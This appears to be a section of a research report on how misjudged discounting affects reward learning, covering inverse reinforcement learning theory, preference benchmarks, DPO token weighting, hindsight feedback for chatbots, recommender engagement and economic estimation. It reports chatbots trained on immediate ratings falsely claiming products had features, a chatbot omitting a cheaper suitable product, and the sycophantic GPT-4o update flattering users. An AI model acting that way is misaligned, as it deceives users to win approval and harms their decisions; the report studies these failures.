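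Their first result is pessimistic. If actions are continuous, then for any finite set of demonstrations and any limit on the model's error, they can construct a person for whom the learned reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This holds even if every demonstrated action is the person's most likely one.

In one example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1. They generally prefer high numbers if the reward parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. But if θ is below 0.001, they also have a strong urge to choose numbers extremely close to 1. This range of θ is so narrow that the urge barely changes their overall behaviour. A learner that doesn't account for the urge infers from a single choice of 1 that θ is about 1, when it is about 0.

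Hong and colleagues consider this construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. It also has little to do with discounting, because someone with a lower γ than the learner assumes isn't especially drawn to the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

Their second result is more optimistic. If both the person's policy and the model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, then

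expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the states that the person visits. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the parameters change, and c is the least amount by which it curves. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. They also describe a small grid where a natural policy breaks the condition, because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

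Even when the condition holds, the bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, one action is worth θ and another is worth 0, with β = 1. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. For θ between 0 and 1, the curvature is at least 0.197, so the squared error is at most about ten times the divergence. If θ can be as high as 10, the curvature can fall to 0.000045, and the multiplier rises to about 44,000.

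Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount causes:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. This is too large to be useful in practice, but the bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors converge.

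Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' assumptions as well as their distance measure. One assumption is that exactly one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Another is strong log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate call rather opaque. They note that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it typically holds.

Strong log-concavity is a very restrictive condition. If two rewards led to the same behaviour in some state, it would require every action there to be more probable under a reward halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one. So every change in the reward must change the person's behaviour in every state. With only two actions, each state has one free probability, and some joint change to two unknown parameters would always leave it the same. The condition can therefore hold only if the reward has fewer unknown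 parameters than there are actions. It also excludes potential shaping, which is why the bound does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's worst case.

In the gridworld experiments, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal that gave a reward of 3 on every later step, or to a nearer waypoint that gave a reward of 1, while avoiding lava. In 30% of moves, the person went in an unintended direction. The learner had to estimate only the goal's reward, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. It assumed a discount factor γ of 0.98, while the person's γ was lower. In all three versions of the grid, the divergence and the error in the learned reward increased with the error in γ, without sudden jumps.

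We can see why if we ignore the unintended moves and assume the goal is eight steps further away than the waypoint. A person with γ = 0.8 values the goal's true reward of 3 at 3 × 0.8⁸ = 0.50, relative to 1 for the waypoint, so they go to the waypoint. A learner that assumes γ = 0.98 can explain this choice only if the goal's reward is less than about 1.18, so it infers a value close to 1. The person's impatience has made the learner undervalue the goal, as in the earlier theory, but the error cannot exceed 2 because the learner does not consider values below 1.

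The same example illustrates the objection to the distance measure. Learning 1.2 instead of 3 is an error of 1.8, but a policy planned with γ = 0.98 would still go to the goal. Learning 1.1 instead of 1.2 is an error of only 0.1, but the policy would go to the waypoint.

Hong and colleagues found the same gradual relationship in a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the learner must infer the landing pad's location. They simulated players who misjudge the craft's acceleration and players who are still learning the game, but did not vary the discount. They also collected games from ten real players, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred location became more accurate as they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy. This is encouraging for attempts to improve models of people, although the learner's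 model was approaching one that was correct by construction.

### A teacher who favours the end of the clip

Simulated people can also compare segments. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning with several imperfect "teachers". One makes random errors that are more common when two segments are close in value, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A third skips pairs in which neither segment is good enough, and a fourth declares a tie when two segments are nearly equal. The "myopic" teacher always prefers the segment with the higher value of

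Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ, with γ = 0.9

Here H is the length of the segment and t runs from 1 to H. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on. Lee and colleagues modelled someone who remembers the end of a segment best. This is the opposite of ordinary discounting, in which the first step has the highest weight. It ranks segments the same way as a discount factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The benchmark therefore tests whether learning is robust to a forgetful teacher, who gives early events too little weight, rather than an impatient one, who undervalues late benefits.

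Segments lasted 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the robot-arm tasks. The bias is strong. In a 50-step segment, the first step has a weight of 0.006, and the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight. The teacher would prefer a robot that stood still for 40 steps and then earned 1.6 per step to one that earned 1 every step, even though the second robot earned about three times as much in total.

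Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. Both fitted the usual undiscounted sum and did not account for the teacher's bias. PrefPPO is their version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE, a strong algorithm at the time, explores before it receives any feedback and rescores its past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Both algorithms often performed poorly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers at random. Lee and colleagues do not name the myopic teacher as a cause of poor performance.

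The bias probably does little harm on the benchmark's tasks. A walking robot does much the same thing throughout a clip, so the last ten steps are a good guide to the rest. The algorithms also take clips from many points in training, so each kind of movement sometimes comes early and sometimes late. As in the earlier example with events X and Y, this spreads the error across all the rewards instead of concentrating it on one. The benchmark's rewards arrive at almost every step, and its designers acknowledge that they did not explore sparse rewards or new environments in depth. A task with long preparation and a single result at the end would be a harder test.

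Results from simulated raters may also not hold for real ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares algorithms using both human preferences and a scripted teacher that always chooses the segment with the higher total reward. Two algorithms performed similarly with both, but a third did much worse with the scripted teacher. The paper concludes that the two kinds of preference are not interchangeable.

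### Choosing a shorter horizon on purpose

The learner in these simulations makes a wrong assumption about delay by mistake, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu show in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that doing so deliberately can be sensible. With few demonstrations, they could often imitate an expert better by using a discount factor below the expert's own, both to infer the reward and to plan with it.

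They explain this with a bound on how much worse the learned policy is than the expert's. The bound has two parts. One is the estimation error from having few demonstrations, and it grows as the assumed horizon gets longer. The other is the bias from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when the assumed discount factor equals the expert's.

The bound is easier to understand if we write it in terms of the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If the expert's discount factor is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, it becomes

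loss ≤ (100 − h) + 2εh²

The number ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. A longer horizon reduces the first part at a constant rate but increases the second part with the square of the horizon. If we treat ε as fixed, the best horizon is 1/(4ε). This is 5 steps (γ = 0.8) if ε is 0.05, and 25 steps (γ = 0.96) if ε is 0.01, which takes 25 times as much data. The expert's own horizon of 100 steps becomes the best choice only with 400 times as much data as when ε is 0.05.

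The bound indicates the direction of this trade more reliably than its size. At ε = 0.05, even the best horizon gives a bound of 97.5, when the largest possible loss for any policy is 100. The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that some reward close to the true one fits the data at some discount factor. It does not show that such a reward exists at each shorter horizon or that the algorithm would find it.

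Xu and colleagues attribute the estimation error to overfitting. With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal for some reward, so the learner has more ways to fit the demonstrations by accident. But this is true only if they restrict the rewards, because, as we saw earlier, an unrestricted reward can explain any behaviour at any discount factor. Their count of policies is valid if, in each state, every possible reward makes the same action immediately best, so that only one policy is possible at γ = 0. Even then, the number of policies affects the bound only modestly. With 100 states and four actions, going from one possible policy to all of them multiplies ε by less than 5 (at 95% confidence), while raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies h² by 10,000.

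Xu and colleagues ran two standard IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid, two with a few rewarding goals and two where the reward depended on nearby objects. The simulated expert acted optimally for a discount factor of γ = 0.99. For each assumed discount factor, they counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The discount factor that produced the fewest such errors was below 0.99 in all four tasks and at every amount of data. With limited data, the number of errors typically fell and then rose sharply as the assumed discount factor increased.

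The best discount factor was high when demonstrations were very scarce, lower with a moderate number, and then rose again as more were added, whereas the simplified bound suggests that more data always favours a longer horizon. Xu and colleagues explain that when the learner has seen the expert in only a few states, it needs a long horizon to work out what the expert would do in the others.

They also found a good discount factor without knowing the expert's. They fitted rewards at 20 different discount factors using 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the discount factor whose reward best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies were almost as good as the best ones the data allowed, and better than those learned with the expert's discount factor. But this procedure selects the discount factor that gives the best imitation, which in these experiments was never the one the expert used.

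This is compatible with the worst-case theorems because Xu and colleagues used the learned reward in the original environment, with the same discount factor they had used to infer it. As we saw earlier, a wrong discount factor need not do harm in that case. With few demonstrations, the shorter horizon also reduces estimation error, which can improve the imitation. Skalse and Abate's theorem instead concerns whether the learned reward ranks all policies correctly, and it assumes perfect data, so there is no estimation error to reduce.

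A reward learned with the wrong discount factor can again cause errors when the environment changes. A goal worth 10 that is 20 steps away is worth about 8.2 at the start to an expert with discount factor γ = 0.99, but 0.12 at γ = 0.8. A learner that assumes 0.8 could explain the expert's walk by adding small rewards along the path. If someone then moved the goal, the learner's policy could keep following the old path.

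## Evidence from language models and recommender systems

Evidence from chatbots and social media feeds is less direct than evidence from simulations, because nobody knows the users' true reward or how they truly discount it. Most of this evidence compares what people choose or approve of in the moment with what they say later or after some thought. Discounting could explain a gap between the two, but so could several other factors.

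### One score for a whole response

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of training such a model on preferences. People compare pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a single number that predicts their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

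This treats the whole response as one action that ends the episode. The discount factor γ therefore has no effect on the comparison, as with any comparison of single-step segments.

Delay could still matter in two ways. The user reads some tokens later than others, usually by a few seconds. The response also has consequences for the user, who may act on it for days or years. The standard method scores all the tokens together, so it has no discount between them, and it has no separate term for consequences. If raters think about consequences at all, the score reflects both their forecast and their weighting of delay. In Marklund and Van Roy's terms, the score is a bootstrapped return, which combines how much the rater likes the response now with what they expect to follow.

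Suppose a user asks about a business plan. A flattering response is worth 1 to them now but leads to a loss of 3 next year, and an honest response is worth 0. A rater who knows about the loss but gives next year a weight of 0.2 values the flattery at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and prefers it about 60% of the time. Another rater gives next year full weight but wrongly believes the loss has only a 20% chance. This rater also values the flattery at 0.4 and makes the same choices.

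The reward model learns the same 0.4 from both raters, although one is impatient and the other is misinformed. Raising the planning discount afterwards can't correct the error, because the learned reward contains no separate loss for the higher discount to reweight.

### Giving earlier tokens more weight

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that does without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that if a language model π is the best possible one for some reward and penalty, the reward must be

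r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the original model and λ is the strength of the penalty. Most papers write β for λ, but this report uses β for the Boltzmann parameter. Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when we compare them. DPO can therefore adjust π directly until the remaining terms predict the recorded choices.

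The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. DPO weights every token in this sum equally, so it is the partial-return model with γ = 1, where each token's reward is λ times its log ratio.

Shao and colleagues propose multiplying the term for token t by γᵗ. They got their best overall results with γ = 0.98. At that value, a token has 13% of the weight of the token 100 places before it, and the first 100 tokens of a long response have about 87% of the total weight.

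Their reasons concern how language models write, not impatience. They found that DPO changes a model's predictions most near the start of a response. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow what can follow, so improving the beginning helps more. They also wanted to reduce DPO's tendency to make responses longer.

In their theoretical analysis, Shao and colleagues evaluate the trained model without any discounting. Their bound on its loss has the form

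loss ≤ 2R(H − h) + 2Rεh²

H is the length of the response in tokens, h is the sum of the weights γᵗ, R is the largest possible reward per token, and ε measures how far the trained model is from the best one. This is the same trade-off that Xu and colleagues described for inverse reinforcement learning, with errors in the policy in place of estimation error. If we treat ε as fixed at 0.01, for example, the best h is 50 tokens, which means a γ of about 0.98 for a long response. Here γ is a tool for training, and a value below 1 doesn't imply that anybody cares less about the end of a response.

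The main experiments used three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote five responses to every prompt, and an existing reward model picked the best and worst for training. The table gives each trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged both.

| Model | DPO, λ = 0.1 | DPO, λ = 0.01 | Decay, γ = 0.98, λ = 0.1 |
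|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 47.6 / 42.4 | 49.9 / 45.2 | 53.5 / 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 53.4 / 56.7 | 57.1 / 65.2 | 59.7 / 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 53.3 / 59.0 | 57.3 / 63.6 | 62.1 / 62.3 |

The paper's headline gains are 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard, based on comparing the last column with the first. Compared with DPO using the weaker penalty, the gains fall to 2.7 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, they fall to about 2 points for Llama and 1 for Gemma, and Mistral does slightly worse with the decay.

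Part of the remaining benefit may also come from a weaker penalty. Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt, so a 100-token prompt multiplies every term in the response by 0.13. This has the same effect as lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.013, which is close to the value that improved ordinary DPO. When they started the decay at the first token of the response, the method still beat DPO, but by much less.

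They also tried giving later tokens more weight. With γ = 1.01, Llama scored 28.1 on Arena-Hard, barely above its 27.6 before any preference training. This supports their view that early tokens matter more, but the overall strength changed again too, since a token 500 places in now has a weight of about 145.

Human judges also preferred the version of Gemma with decay. Four people each compared 50 pairs of responses from the two versions on each benchmark. With a tie counted as half a win, the version with decay won 67% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard.

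There is reasonable evidence that weighting early tokens more improves training, though the improvement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. This isn't evidence about how people discount, because a reward model chose the training pairs and the best γ was picked by benchmark scores. The method also doesn't account for consequences for the user. If raters prefer a flattering response because they don't foresee the harm it will do, the decay only changes which of its tokens get most of the credit.

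### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied the effect of having raters judge advice before they see its results. A customer's rating of a shop's chatbot depends partly on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. If customers rate the conversation before the product arrives, training can reward the chatbot for raising their expectations.

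Liang and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters the outcome before they give a rating. Letting people make bad purchases to collect training data would be slow and possibly unethical, so a language model simulates the outcome instead. The simulation depends on what the customer bought but not on what the chatbot told them, so the chatbot can't improve the apparent outcome by describing the product falsely.

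The experiments used chatbots that recommended products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television, and could choose one of three products or none. The chatbot could see a list of each product's features, but the customer could not. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers. Each simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and judged which shop's service was better, so each judgment compared two whole conversations. In the hindsight version, the customer learned before judging whether the product had the needed feature.

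Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a product with the feature scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so the maximum score was 1.

With immediate feedback, a Llama 2 chatbot trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value of its customers' decisions was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When feedback came after simulated outcomes instead, the rating fell to 0.41 and the true value rose to 0.18. With DPO, the true value rose from −0.51 to 0.18. Simulating the outcomes didn't require a large model, since the true value under PPO was still 0.12 when Llama 2 simulated them itself.

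The effects also carried over to other tasks. Although the training involved only shopping, Llama 3's average score on a benchmark that tests whether models make up facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with hindsight. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

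| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, but it doesn't show that people discount the future. The whole study took about five minutes, and participants learned the outcome almost at once. They gave high ratings because they believed the chatbot, and a perfectly patient person would have done the same. Hindsight would also help with an impatient rater, since an outcome that has already happened is no longer delayed. So if hindsight improves the ratings, we can't tell from that alone whether the raters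 had been misled, impatient or both.

The theory behind the method does include the human discount. Liang and colleagues assume that the user discounts exponentially with factor γ. They show that if a simulation runs N steps past the conversation, the error in the estimated difference between two outcomes is at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With N = 50, this bound is about 0.05 times the range for a user with γ = 0.9, but about 60 times the range for a user with γ = 0.99. A patient user therefore needs a much longer simulation, and deciding when to stop it requires knowing roughly how patient the user is.

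The experiments also leave some doubt about how well the method works outside a shop. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but harder to check the effects of career advice. Liang and colleagues note that complex, multi-stage processes may need a more adaptive simulation. The evidence for using simulated customers is encouraging but small in scale. The model's preferred shop matched that of the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios.

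Even in the shopping task, a chatbot trained with incomplete hindsight could give misleading advice. In one case, a $950 dishwasher and a $770 one both had the adjustable racks that the customer needed. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and said that it was the only suitable option. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but never heard about the cheaper machine, so they had no reason to complain.

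### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ChatGPT showed what looks like a similar problem. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

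OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a more complicated cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

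Testing did not stop the model's release. A small group of users tried the model in a randomised comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. The comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The ratings and preferences, at least, record users' reactions soon after a response, so they could easily share the bias of the new training signal.

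These accounts do not isolate discounting as the cause of the sycophancy. "Short-term feedback" describes when OpenAI collected the ratings, not how users weighed the future. Some users may have believed flattery that they would have rejected if they had known better, as in the shopping experiments. Others may have enjoyed it, expected no harm and come to none. The main problem may also have been the balance between reward signals. Neither account reports a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. Such a comparison would show how much the signal contributed, but it would not separate users' impatience from misplaced trust.

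### When a longer session is not a better one

Recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for a user, often learn from behaviour alone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the companies that run these systems to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

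In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if so the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing elsewhere. Once the reflective side has had enough, it leaves at the first opportunity. The average session length and the user's average net value are then

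length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective side wants, and the second covers the items the user consumes on impulse afterwards. The reflective side foresees those extra items, so the user stays away if the total value would be negative.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1, so that each item is worth a net 1 while the reflective side is interested and −1 afterwards:

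| Content | p | q | Average session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.889 | 9 items | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.84 | 0.8 | None | 0 |

Both of the middle changes lengthen the average session from five items to nine, but one nearly doubles the value to the user and the other removes most of it. A company that sees only session lengths cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more tempting, sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the content that produces the longest sessions has zero value to the user.

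Tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so some temptation can be good for the user. Suppose that v rises from 2 to 2 + p as temptation increases, with q still 0.8. The user's value is then highest at a p of about 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items and are worth 6.5. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.9, where they average 14.5 items and are again worth nothing. Engagement and value therefore rise together until p reaches about 0.55, but between 0.55 and 0.9 sessions get longer as their value falls.

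Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy. A real company may also earn more from longer sessions, but their result shows that better motives alone would not solve the problem.

### Impulse is not a discount factor

The two sides value different things, so this is more than a case of a learner using the wrong discount, even though the impulsive side ignores everything but the present item. Once the reflective side has had enough, each extra item lowers its utility by 1 and brings no later benefit. If that side were in full control, the user would leave at once, whatever their discount factor.

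An observer who assumed that the user was an optimal exponential discounter would therefore have to conclude that the user valued some of the extra items at least as much as leaving. As with the unused gym membership, choosing a different γ would not change this conclusion. The observer would need a model in which people sometimes act against their own valuation.

Assuming the wrong discount produces a different kind of error. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 4 after three steps, the person chose according to how they weighted delay, and an observer could correct the error by assuming the right discount.

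A system that only maximises clicks or viewing time makes neither inference. It does not model how the user weighs delay, so it has no inference discount that could be wrong. Its designers have instead assumed that whatever people do more of is better for them. The result can resemble a reward learned with the wrong discount, but a better estimate of γ would not fix it.

### What people say about their feeds

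Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what users engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

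Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

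Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. For political tweets at least, the algorithm's ranking was not the one people said they preferred. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred it, so engagement still carried some information about what people wanted.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed. Most of this reduction came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets by political opponents, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people more of what they say they want may therefore have drawbacks that their answers don't reveal.

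The study has some practical limitations. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about roughly twenty tweets in a row may also have tired them. The third feed could include only those tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, whereas a real system could search a far larger pool.

It matters more for discounting that participants gave their opinion immediately after reading each tweet. The study therefore compares a quick reaction with a considered answer, rather than an early judgement with a later one. The difference fits Kleinberg and colleagues' account of an impulsive and a reflective side, but it doesn't measure how much weight people give to later outcomes. People may also say they want less political anger because that seems the right answer to give.

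### Causes that usage data cannot separate

Suppose a company finds that a month after giving a piece of advice a thumbs-up, users often regret following it. If they were misinformed about the consequences, they need more accurate advice. If they knew about the consequences but gave them little weight, the company would have to decide whether their earlier or later judgement should count. If they pressed the button on impulse, asking the question differently might be enough.

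The company could distinguish the first two causes by telling users exactly what will happen and randomly varying how soon it will happen. If their ratings changed with the delay, they would be discounting, provided they believed what they were told and had no other reason to care about the date. In ordinary usage data, the delay changes together with the user's beliefs and the content. Neither the shopping experiments nor the Twitter audit varied the delay.

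Randomised tests of a product don't solve this problem unless they measure something other than engagement or immediate approval. Twitter's experiments showed that its algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, and OpenAI's test suggested that users liked the new model. Neither result shows whether users were better off. In the nine-item session example, a larger test would measure the average length more precisely, but the value to the user could still be 9 or 1.

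## Remedies: estimating the discount or planning without knowing it

A company can vary how soon things happen to its users, but most records of behaviour were made outside any experiment. Economists have spent decades inferring preferences from such records with a method called dynamic discrete choice. Like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it treats each choice as one step in a plan and looks for rewards that make the plan sensible. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that the usual dynamic discrete choice model is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, so economists' findings about estimating discounts also apply to IRL.

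### Why economists usually assume the discount

The best-known application is John Rust's 1987 study of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, whose maintenance superintendent decided each month which buses needed a new engine. Replacing an engine costs money now but saves money later, so his decisions reflect both that cost and his patience.

Suppose a buyer makes a single decision about an engine that would save him 1 per month for ten months, and he buys it 27% of the time, a log-odds of −1. If he doesn't discount, the engine must cost him 11, since −11 + 10 = −1. If his monthly γ is 0.9, the savings are worth only 5.86, so the cost must be 6.86. Both accounts fit his choice, but if the engine saved money for only five months, he would buy it 0.2% of the time without discounting and 4% of the time with it.

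Rust fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999, which reduces the weight of a cost by only about 0.1% per year of delay, and estimated the other quantities given that value. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that once the analyst fixes the reward of one reference action in each state, every discount factor has exactly one set of remaining rewards that reproduces the choices. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often lacks economic justification, because estimated discount factors vary widely across populations and kinds of choice.

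According to Rawat and Rust, fixing the discount in advance was still common in 2026, though some researchers estimate it along with the reward.

### Changing the future but not the present

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some factor affects a person's prospects but not the reward of what they are doing now. If the person responds to that factor, they must be giving some weight to the future, and the size of the response shows how much.

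One of Abbring and Daljord's examples is a petrol loyalty scheme, studied by Rossi, in which drivers bought more often as their points built up. Suppose a driver can claim a gift after ten purchases. A driver with nine points who buys today can claim it on the next visit, but for a driver with two points the gift is too far off to matter. Drivers with a full card claim the gift 95% of the time. If not claiming it is worth 0, the value of being able to claim it is −ln(0.05), or 3.0, in the economic model. Suppose also that drivers with two points buy petrol 50% of the time and drivers with nine points buy it 92% of the time, so the log-odds are 0 and 2.4. If petrol is worth the same today to both groups, the whole difference in log-odds comes from the gift, so 3.0γ = 2.4 and the discount factor γ is 0.8.

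The estimate is right only if the assumption is. If drivers enjoy seeing a card fill up, and this accounts for 0.6 of the difference, then the true γ is 0.6. People who drive a lot will also tend to have more points and need more petrol, which would make them look more patient than they are. The data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. A difference of more than 3.0 would need a γ above 1, and if drivers with nine points bought less often than the others, no positive γ would fit.

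Abbring and Daljord prove that one valid exclusion restriction in general only narrows the discount factor γ to a set of separate values, although economists had widely assumed that it was enough to determine γ. The set is finite if we rule out values very close to 1. It can contain more than one value when a choice has good and bad consequences at different delays. For example, a loan that brings 10 on the next step and requires a repayment of 10 on the step after is worth 10γ − 10γ² today. If the offer of the loan raises the log-odds of some choice by 1.6, γ could be 0.8, or it could be 0.2, because a very impatient person gives the repayment little weight. Abbring and Daljord also construct a data set with three states and two actions that fits discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95.

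This problem does not arise in some settings. In the bus example, an exclusion restriction would be a pair of mileages at which a bus costs the same to run this month, although one is closer to expensive wear. If the superintendent replaces the engine next month, he will have a new engine then whether or not he also replaces it this month, so this month's choice has no effect beyond that point. The equation for γ is therefore linear and has one solution. More generally, if following the reference action for n steps removes the effect of today's choice, there are at most n solutions. Using several restrictions also helps, because the true discount has to satisfy all of them. If one allows 0.2 and 0.8 and another allows 0.5 and 0.8, only 0.8 satisfies both.

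Drug insurance under Medicare, the American public health programme for older people, is a more consequential example. In data that Abbring and Daljord describe, patients paid 25% of further drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looked ahead would cut back earlier if they were nearing that threshold late in the year. The exclusion restriction is that, below the threshold, the value of a prescription to a patient does not depend on how much has been spent so far. This is plausible for the same patient over a few weeks, but less so across different patients, because those who have spent more may be sicker.

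These methods also assume that people know what rewards to expect. A patient who has never heard of the threshold will look impatient, and so will a driver who doesn't discount the future but thinks there is a 20% chance that the petrol station will withdraw the gift. Misinformed and impatient users were hard to tell apart in the chatbot experiments, and an exclusion restriction doesn't solve this problem.

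### The mammography study

The burden of a mammogram is immediate, but any benefit may come years later, so present bias could explain why some women put it off. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, fitted a model to adult women's decisions about mammography. Their model uses the quasi-hyperbolic weights bδᵗ introduced earlier and adds a third parameter, the value of b that a woman expects to have in future. This expected value is 1 if she is naive and her actual b if she is sophisticated. Fang and Wang report evidence of both present bias and naivety.

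The study relied on exclusion restrictions, and its published version of 2015 contained a proof that enough of them will determine the rewards and all three parameters for almost all data sets. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, call this result void and its proof incorrect and incomplete. The proof relies on there being more equations than unknowns, and applies a theorem that holds for all data sets outside a negligible set of exceptions. But a model with more equations than unknowns fits hardly any conceivable data set. All the data that the model could generate fall among the exceptions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

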